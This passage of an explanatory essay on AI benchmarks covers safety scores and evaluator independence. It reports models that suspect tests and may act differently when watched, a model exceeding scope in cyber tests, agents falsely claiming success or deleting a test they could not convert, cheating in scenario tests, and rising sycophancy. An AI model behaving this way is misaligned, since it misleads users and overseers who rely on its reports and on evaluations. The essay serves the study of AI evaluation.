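Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the latest score, which has a standard error of about 3 points. Luck in the choice of projects therefore can't explain the rise.

Scores on conventional benchmarks rose over the same period, so higher scores went with more finished work, but they were a poor guide to how much work the models finished. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet it scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table.

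One reason for such differences is that a project fails if any essential part is wrong. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the agent has the same, independent chance of success on each. If that chance is 83%, it completes the project 2.4% of the time (0.83²⁰). At 96%, it completes the project 44% of the time. A moderate gain on short tasks can therefore produce a large gain in finished projects.

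This model is too simple to explain all the results. It predicts that agents fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found no such pattern. Agents took minutes to finish some work that takes people hours, such as coding or digital art, and failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

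Better harnesses also contributed to the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The model still mattered a great deal, since Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% in a similar set-up.

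Any comparison over time also depends on using the same kind of grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on four earlier models. On two newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking still correlated closely with the human one (0.90, where 1 is a perfect match). This is Hardt's pattern again, since changing the grader changed the percentages but largely preserved the order. One of GPT-5.5's projects could mislead a judge because the agent delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

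Human grading has limits too. In the first round, the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed. If two evaluators had each accepted a random 3% of projects, they would still have agreed about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

The automation rate is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. It counts a $20 project as much as a $2,000 one. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. A nearly finished design counts as a failure, even if it would save a professional several hours. On the other hand, the index leaves out work that requires talking with a client or working in a team.

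### Why benchmarks agree with each other

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, mainly because some models are better at almost everything. Zhang and colleagues calculated the single number for each model that best accounted for its scores on all 24 benchmarks. This number explained 70% of the variation among models as released and 86% after equal preparation. It rose with the amount of computing developers used for initial training.

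Benchmarks can also agree because they have the same format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. In a smaller group of tests, two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to correlate more strongly than two that were said to measure the same thing. The effect of a shared format was twice as large.

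The wide range of models in such studies makes the agreement look stronger than it is among the best models. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of r across all models, and the scores of the leading models spread only k times as widely as those of the whole group. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among the leading models is

rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

If two tests have a correlation of r = 0.9 across all models, and the standard deviation of the top models' scores on one test is k = 0.2 times that of all models, the correlation among the top models is 0.38. Two tests that give low scores to the same weak models may therefore rank different models first among the top five, and customers usually want to know which of those is best.

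### What a combined index hides

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each combine many benchmarks into one number. Such an index mostly captures the general ability that raises nearly all scores. It is also less affected by chance than a single benchmark's score is. If ten tests have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 points, their average has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Averaging also hides strengths and weaknesses. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, a model that gains 20 points on one test and loses 10 on another goes up by one point. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Opus 5 was well ahead on tests of office work, but Fable 5 recalled more facts. A company that needs reports written and one that needs reliable answers from memory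 could reasonably choose different models.

Epoch AI's index can also hide large differences. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 2 points on the index and by more than 21 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The averaging may have helped readers here, because SWE-Bench Pro had many broken tasks and an index limits how much one bad benchmark can distort the overall score.

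The method of combining scores can decide which model comes first. Suppose an index orders models A and B by their average rank on three tests. A beats B on two of them, so A's average is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two more models join, which score below both A and B on those two tests but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on the third test and its average becomes 2, so B takes first place although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt warns that rankings based on many different tasks are sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

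### Which conclusions a score supports

A clear lead in the same harness is good evidence that a model is better at tasks like those in the test, if the items are sound and haven't leaked. If the model also leads on several tests with different makers and formats, it is a sensible first choice for a task that nobody has tested. A lead of one or two points on an index is too small to justify that choice, because models with similar totals may have very different strengths.

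A benchmark score doesn't measure what share of a company's work a model can do. A model that solves 80% of a coding test may produce acceptable code much less than 80% of the time, and a 10-point gain doesn't mean that programmers will finish 10% sooner.

A company that needs such figures has to try the models on its own work. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 past tasks, a lead of about 9 points would be statistically significant. The staff who judge the results should apply the standards they use for each other's work, and record how long they spend correcting the models' mistakes.

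## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

General ability raises scores on most benchmarks, including many that developers cite as evidence of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety benchmarks overlap with general ability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety. The title refers to presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety, as a developer might do by training a larger model and advertising its better score on a test of truthfulness.

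### Separating safety from ability

The method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Rescale each test's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counts more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 rescaled scores that spreads the models as widely as possible. This sum is a model's capability score.
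4. Rank the models by capability score and by their scores on a safety test, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. A small invented example shows the calculation. With only two ability tests whose scores rise together, the analysis gives both the same weight, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2:

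| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | −1.62 | 55% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 45% | −1.43 | 62% | 52% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% | 66% |
| D | 70% | 75% | 1.43 | 78% | 58% |
| E | 80% | 70% | 1.62 | 85% | 61% |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in mathematics and 0.88 below it in knowledge, which gives (−1.41 − 0.88)/√2 = −1.62. Spearman's correlation is

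ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models. On the ethics quiz only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. For resistance to flattery Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. The ethics quiz adds little to what the ability tests already show, while the flattery test measures something else.

### Which tests mostly measured ability

Ren and colleagues arranged all the scores so that a higher one means a safer model. These are some of their results:

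| Test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, with a language model as judge | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' preferences | 0.62 |
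| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, two ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68. The table includes GPQA because its makers hoped its difficulty would help researchers study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

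The values in the middle of the table are uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% interval for Discrim-Eval runs from about −0.06 to 0.64, and for Chatbot Arena it runs from about 0.31 to 0.81. Several of the models came from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is still much too large to be due to chance.

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral problem, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the different results, but they warn against guessing from a test's description. Basart and his co-author Dan Hendrycks helped write both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, so the finding on ETHICS is a criticism of their own work.

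The negative correlation for sycophancy means more capable models flattered users more. Chat training, which rewards answers that people like, can't be the only cause, because models without it showed almost the same correlation (−0.66).

Two halves of one test can measure different things. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and a biased model may respond with a stereotype. The other half supplies the answer, so it mainly tests reading, and scores on it correlated with capability at 0.77. BBQ's makers included this half for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

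The choice of formula matters too. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers it is 70% sure of. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). A model that is always 50% sure and right half the time scores 0.25, while one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model scores much better. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

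Newer safety tests focus more on how models behave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, acceptance of human correction, and scheming. Models face conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that grows over several turns. Human raters judged the scenarios realistic. A model can't do well on such a test just by knowing the right answer, but the test's makers still need to measure how closely scores correlate with models' ability.

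### When safety needs ability

A high correlation with capability doesn't discredit a safety test. A model can't warn a patient about a dangerous drug combination unless it knows the drugs interact, and an agent can't protect important files if it can't tell which ones matter. If more capable models make fewer of these mistakes, a good test should show it. Ren and colleagues themselves expect more capable systems to cause fewer accidents, although such systems could do more harm if misused.

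Nor does a low correlation make a test good. A test that gave out marks at random would have a correlation near 0.

A high correlation weakens a developer's claim that its safety work caused an improvement. Suppose one extra point of capability score usually goes with 5 extra points on a truthfulness test. A new model scores 2 points higher than its predecessor on capability and 12 points higher on truthfulness. The capability gain alone would predict 10 of those 12 points. The other 2 may come from safety work, but on a test of 500 items they could easily be luck.

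Users get a more truthful model either way, but the distinction matters to anyone deciding which research to fund or judging whether a developer's safety work is keeping up with its models. A more direct check is to train two copies of a model, one with the safety method and one without, and compare their safety and ability.

### When a model suspects a test

A safety score is also hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as people intend.

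Such a suspicion doesn't show that the model behaved any differently. The difficulty is that a test's overall failure rate mixes two situations:

f = su + (1 − s)v,

where s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, u is its failure rate in those cases and v its failure rate in the others. If ordinary work rarely arouses suspicion, users need to know v.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of test cases, and let v be its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. If it never suspects one, v is also 1%. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, v could be anything from 0 to 25%, because all the failures might be among the other 4%. Looking only at that 4% doesn't help much, because a benchmark of 1,000 cases would include only 40 of them. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, v could be as high as 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning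 it.

Anthropic looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examined the results for the released Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, a judge model connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

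A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it believes nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a suspected test deserves less weight, since it may depend on the suspicion.

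Two evaluators can also interpret the same improvement differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's cybersecurity tests and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised they were being tested.

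Evaluators could estimate how much signs of a test change a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. They can also use evidence from outside fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### AILuminate and Arena's Alignment Index

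What a safety ranking measures depends heavily on its data. Of two public rankings, AILuminate is based on replies to prompts that specialists wrote for the purpose, while Arena's Alignment Index is based on how agents behave in sessions with real users.

| | AILuminate | Arena Alignment Index |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | MLCommons, a non-profit consortium | Arena, a company |
| Funding | Membership fees from companies, among other sources | Investors and customers, including AI developers |
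| Data | More than 24,000 written prompts, some of them hidden | About 90,000 agent sessions |
| Models at launch | 13 | 27 |
| What counts against a model | Replies that break the written guidelines | Unrequested actions, false attributions and false claims of success |

MLCommons, then best known for its MLPerf tests of computing speed, launched AILuminate in December 2024. *AILuminate*, the paper on version 1.0, lists 12 hazard categories. Four cover crime (violent, non-violent, sexual, and the sexual exploitation of children), and one covers weapons that kill indiscriminately. The other seven are self-harm and suicide, hate, sexual content, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, and specialised advice on subjects such as health or elections. The data company Toloka says it curated 12,000 of the benchmark's prompts, in English and French.

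Developers can use a public set of practice prompts to improve their models. MLCommons keeps other prompts hidden so that developers can't fit a model to them. It combined several specialised language models and trained them further to classify which replies break the guidelines. Combining them should reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Arena found that language models pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick them.

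Each model gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The grade depends partly on how often small open reference models break the same guidelines. If MLCommons chose safer reference models, another model's grade could fall even if its replies stayed the same.

The grade covers a narrow part of safety. Version 1.0 tests replies to one prompt at a time, so it leaves out harm that develops over a long conversation. It also doesn't test for bias or for what an agent does with tools. MLCommons warns that the prompts don't come from real users and that the results vary considerably because of the choice of prompts and errors in automatic grading. It has since added French results and a draft test of how far a model's safety drops when a user tries to get around its safeguards.

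A model that refused every request would give no harmful replies, but it would be useless. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) therefore also tests whether models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common tricks are used to get around their refusals.

Arena released its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, in the same announcement as its $200 million investment. The index covers cases where an agent does things the user didn't ask for, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or claims to have finished work that it hasn't. Arena's examples of failures include deleting files without permission and reporting checks that never took place.

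These sessions come from people who want something done, so they look less like a test to a model than AILuminate's prompts do. Arena makes the same argument, according to IT之家, and says fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects them. The argument is good, but Arena sells evaluations based on its users' activity, so it benefits if customers accept that argument. Some visitors also come to Arena to try models out, and their requests may look like tests.

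Real sessions contain few serious failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. If Arena's 90,000 sessions are divided evenly among its models, each model has about 3,300. At a failure rate near 2%, two models would have to differ by about 0.7 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant, so a ranking of models with similar rates would be unreliable.

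Users' requests also limit what the index can detect. Arena reports that only 41% of its agent sessions in one week involved running commands on a computer. A model that would delete the wrong files has fewer chances to do so in the other sessions.

The alignment index ranks models differently from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). In the first alignment ranking, several OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. In the coding ranking of 22 November, Opus 5.5 was second and GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th. New models joined between the two rankings, but that can't explain why these two models' order reversed. Arena also found that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, so safety and ability may still rise together across all 27 models. Arena could settle this by publishing the correlation that Ren and colleagues recommend.

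Other safety rankings give different results. Grok 4.7 was among Arena's highest-scoring models, yet it cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests. Both results can be correct, because Gray Swan builds scenarios that encourage shortcuts, while many ordinary requests do not. Gray Swan's result matters more to a company that plans to leave an agent unsupervised with access to important systems than to a person who checks each answer.

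### When a score helps to sell or release a model

MLCommons presented AILuminate as an analysis that companies could use immediately in their decisions, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, said companies had no standard way to evaluate the safety of AI products. But MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells buyers not to rely on the benchmark alone and to consult qualified outside assessors, a warning that advertisements quoting the grade seldom have room for.

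Developers can also pick the ranking that suits them. xAI could truthfully advertise Grok 4.7's place on Arena's index without mentioning Gray Swan. A customer would have to know both rankings to notice the omission.

Developers have a stronger incentive to score well when the score determines whether they may release a model. Suppose a model must give fewer than 10 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts. A model whose true rate of harmful replies is 1.2% would pass by luck about 24% of the time. If the developer may try five times with new prompts and needs only one pass, the chance of passing rises to about 75%. Such a rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count the results of all of them.

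Limiting attempts at a test doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on similar prompts. No public evidence shows that a developer has done this for AILuminate or for Arena's index. Google DeepMind advertised an unsuitable score on BBQ, but that doesn't show that it trained a model for the test.

The best evidence on training for safety benchmarks comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a research project in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers told AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and used the results to look for improvements. They worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and harmful replies to manipulative prompts.

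The project measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A rise from 60% to 90%, for example, is 75% of the possible improvement. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

General ability stayed about the same, so it can't explain the gains. The improvements also carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer automated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Training for a safety benchmark can therefore make a model safer in ways the benchmark doesn't directly test. But these checks were also tests, so they can't show how the models would behave with real users.

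## Who should write and hold the test data?

Anyone can check a public test item for mistakes, but any developer can also train a model on it. A private item stays out of training data for longer, but outsiders have to take the owner's word that the question is clear and the answer is right. For example, outsiders could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but they can't check Gray Swan's private scenarios.

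### Secret questions, public design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that turns the marks into a score. The design is the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

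Their model is the SAT, an American university admission test. Its owner, the College Board, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The paper compares it with four AI benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Privacy of content | Openness of design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Strict control of live questions | Extensive documentation |
| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Medium to high | Moderate |
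| SEAL, Scale AI's private leaderboards | High | Low to moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high, since visitors write new prompts | Moderate |
| HELM, Stanford's broad test of language models | Low | High |

None of the four AI benchmarks fully combines secret test data with published methods. NIST comes close because it keeps its test data secret, often even after an evaluation, and publishes its protocols and error analyses. It also sells no face-recognition software. Arena releases only a fraction of its prompts and votes, although the paper describes all of them as public.

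The line between content and design is unclear for the scoring formula, where it matters most. Truong and colleagues count the formula as content and argue that Arena's published formula invites developers to optimise for it, but elsewhere they want scoring criteria to be public. Economic theory gives some support for secrecy. If a benchmark's owner announces several measures but not their weights, a developer has a reason to work on all of them. In the model they cite, this helps when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the owner does. But hidden weights also prevent outsiders from noticing if an owner has chosen them to favour a customer. The owner could avoid this by fixing the weights before the test and publishing them afterwards.

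The UK AI Security Institute reports that its Canadian counterpart favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold data on chemical, biological or cyber threats because releasing it could help attackers as well as contaminate training data.

Developers can see test questions that are hidden from the public. An evaluator who tests a commercial model usually sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer could store them all, whereas a student who takes the SAT remembers a few at most. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing private questions regularly and limiting how often an evaluator uses them.

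### How PeerBench would renew its questions

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, want AI tests to resemble supervised exams. Every model would run in the same sealed computing environment on unpublished questions, and the evaluators would keep a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. Their proposal, PeerBench, relies on many question writers instead of one owner:

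1. A contributor writes a test and a program that scores the answers. A central server stores a cryptographic fingerprint of both, a short code that would no longer match if the contributor changed anything.
2. The server schedules the test for every registered model. Each model answers it once, and the contributor records the answers and scores.
3. The server chooses at least three reviewers at random. They see small samples of the test as images, which are harder to copy, and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
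4. The server calculates how much the test will count.
5. The test joins a bank of limited size. To make room, the server retires a test that counts for nothing or, if there is none, the oldest one.
6. The server publishes the retired test with the models' answers, the scores and the reviews, and never uses it for a new score.

The weight of a test is

w = max(0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, r/100)),

where q is the average rating and r the contributor's reputation. A test with a rating of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. A model's score is the weighted average of its results. The formula lets reputation compensate for a poor test: one rated 0 by reviewers still gets a weight of 0.6 if its author has a reputation of 200, as much as a newcomer's test rated 0.86. Wohnig and colleagues describe the formula as open to change.

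Reviewers earn reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see each other's ratings, so they can protect their standing by copying the others. The only reviewer to flag a wrong answer key would lose standing. Outsiders can catch such errors once the test is retired and published, but by then it has already affected the ranking.

The main limit the paper acknowledges is timing. In the fairest arrangement, contributors would write the tests before a model's release, all models would take them at the same time, and nobody would use them again. That would require a constant supply of good questions, and models from different rounds would be hard to compare. The prototype instead scores each new model as soon as it arrives. The model's developer may already have seen the current questions when an earlier model answered them, so the first score is preliminary until all of those tests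 have been retired. With 1,000 tests in the bank and ten retired each day, this would take 100 days, which is longer than the gap of little more than two months between Anthropic's releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

The prototype also lacks the sealed environment. Developers connect their models from their own servers, so they can see each question. PeerBench has a working website, but the paper reports no trial and so gives no evidence that enough specialists would contribute or that reviewers would catch bad tests. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that NIST, MLCommons or a new foundation could run the exam, funded by fees and public money. Public benchmarks would remain available for practice.

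### How repeated attempts wear out a hidden test

A hidden test can lose its value even if no question leaks, because every score reveals a little about the answer key. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no skill. In a competition with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no items, the attacker submits random answers hundreds of times and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. By luck, these agree with the key slightly more often than not. To raise the score, the attacker then combines them by choosing the most common answer for each item.

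The gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. After 400 submissions, the combined answers would score about 57% on the hidden items but still 50% on new ones. Picking the highest-scoring of the 400 submissions would gain only about 2 points. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, an ordinary leaderboard showed this false progress while the score on 8,000 other items stayed close to 50%.

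If a developer tries hundreds of versions of a model and keeps each change that raises the score on the hidden test, some of those changes will be real improvements, but others will have raised the score only by chance.

The Ladder algorithm limits what each attempt reveals. It publishes a new result only if the error rate is lower than the best published one by more than a set margin, η. It then rounds the result to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old result. With a margin of 1 point, a series of submissions might go as follows:

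| Submission | Measured error | Error needed for an update | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | Below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | Below 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | Below 28% | 27% |
| 6 | 26.3% | Below 26% | 27% |
| 7 | 25.8% | Below 26% | 26% |

After the fourth submission, the developer learns only that any improvement was too small. Since an error rate can't fall below zero, the published figure can change only about 100 times with this margin, however many models the developer submits.

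Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the gap between the published error and the true error of the best submission is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between reported scores and true performance can grow like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on 4,000 items would multiply that gap by ten, but would multiply the Ladder's bound on it by only 1.1. "The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also proves that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log(k)/n).

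The guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the full formula gives an error bound of at least about 22 points at 95% confidence, whatever the margin. But the bound covers the worst possible strategy, and in the simulated attack the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce. Blum and Hardt also rescored a real competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from about 200 teams, and the top of the ranking barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to the hidden items, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm there but doesn't show that it prevented overfitting.

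Organisers may not know which margin to choose, so a second version of the algorithm sets it to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. If two models get different results on 20% of the items, this margin is 0.7 points with 4,000 items. With 53 items, the number of solutions Epoch AI withheld in FrontierMath's first three tiers, it is about 6 points, so the Ladder would hide many real improvements.

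A participant with several accounts can also get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If an organiser treated 27 private variants from one developer as separate participants, the guarantee would require 27 times as many items. The organiser should therefore run one Ladder for all of a developer's models.

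### Choosing who writes a test

These protections work only if the people who write and hold the items are competent and honest. A memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative offers a way to choose them. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four arrangements:

| Who develops the test | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to secrets | High cost, little growth in outside expertise |
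| A government institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight | High cost, work of coordination |
| Outsiders with grants from governments or companies | Flexibility, repetition by several groups | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI developer | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

The memo announces nine criteria for choosing among them but numbers eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The table applies them to two tests. The bioweapons column largely follows an example in the memo, and the coding column applies the same criteria to a set of repair tasks from unpublished software:

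| Criterion | Detailed help with bioweapons | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Rare, partly inside government | Common among programmers |
| Secrecy | May need classified data | Needs no state secrets |
| Urgency | High if no adequate test exists | Low, since many tests exist |
| Need for the right incentives | Very high, as many people could die | Moderate |
| Access to the model | Extensive | Ordinary paid access |
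| Cost | High | Moderate |
| Skill in the method | Finding ways around safeguards | Writing clear tasks and fair tests |
| Ease of checking the test | Low | High |

Officials first ask who is able to develop the test, and then which of those developers are suitable. Suitability depends on speed, independence, and whether a public body could detect a bad test from a developer whose interests differ from the public's.

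Few organisations have the knowledge, security clearance and access needed to develop the bioweapons test. A developer might have some of these, but it has a conflict of interest, and outsiders would struggle to check its work. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes should develop the test. For a test of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological information, they recommend instead that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify.

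Many organisations could write the coding test, so the writer can be chosen for its independence. A university group or non-profit with a grant seems best. A developer could contribute tasks too, provided someone else checks them and holds the hidden ones. A company that also sells practice tasks to developers would be a poor choice to hold the hidden tasks.

The criteria have no weights, so they can't settle hard cases. If a risk is urgent and only the developer can build a test quickly, officials still have to decide how much independence to give up. The paper says its framework isn't a detailed algorithm.

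### What independent evaluators promise

Many outside evaluators depend on developers for money, access or staff. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research organisations, published AEF-1, a common standard with minimum conditions and a checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

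AEF-1 bars companies from having organisational or financial control over the evaluators that test their systems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies, goes further. Under its conditions, developers shouldn't own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. Scale AI would probably not meet these conditions with any developer that buys its training data.

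Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, though it had carried out none by November 2026. In 2025 it received no money from AI companies, but unconditional donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. Neither Epoch AI nor Arena publishes such a breakdown. Still, disclosing this dependence doesn't remove it, and 38% is a large share of revenue to lose.

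The rules on publication are stronger. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder control over its reports or put a subject off limits. The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and be free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company. Epoch AI's right to publish any model's FrontierMath score gives similar protection.

Access is harder to regulate, because a developer can punish a harsh report by not inviting its author back. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several organisations, and asks evaluators to disclose what access they had. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access for evaluators, which would give developers less power over them.

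AEF-1 is weakest on staff ties. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" for an assessment of Anthropic even though one evaluator was discussing a job there. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Transluce's minimum rule bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or if they, a spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it. That rule doesn't cover recent jobs either, though Transluce also requires staff to report other potential conflicts.

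AEF-1 also allows evaluators to assess their investors' competitors. OpenAI announced the research company Goodfire as an outside assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid the work. Bak-Coleman's cases show that evaluators can satisfy the checklist despite conflicts of interest, but not that any of these evaluators changed a result.

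Under some proposals, whoever pays for an evaluation would not choose the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for developers to pay into a common fund, started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. With a common fund, the company under test would no longer pay its evaluator directly, but developers as a group could still favour lenient evaluators if their own industry body chose who got the money.

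### When private questions are worth their price

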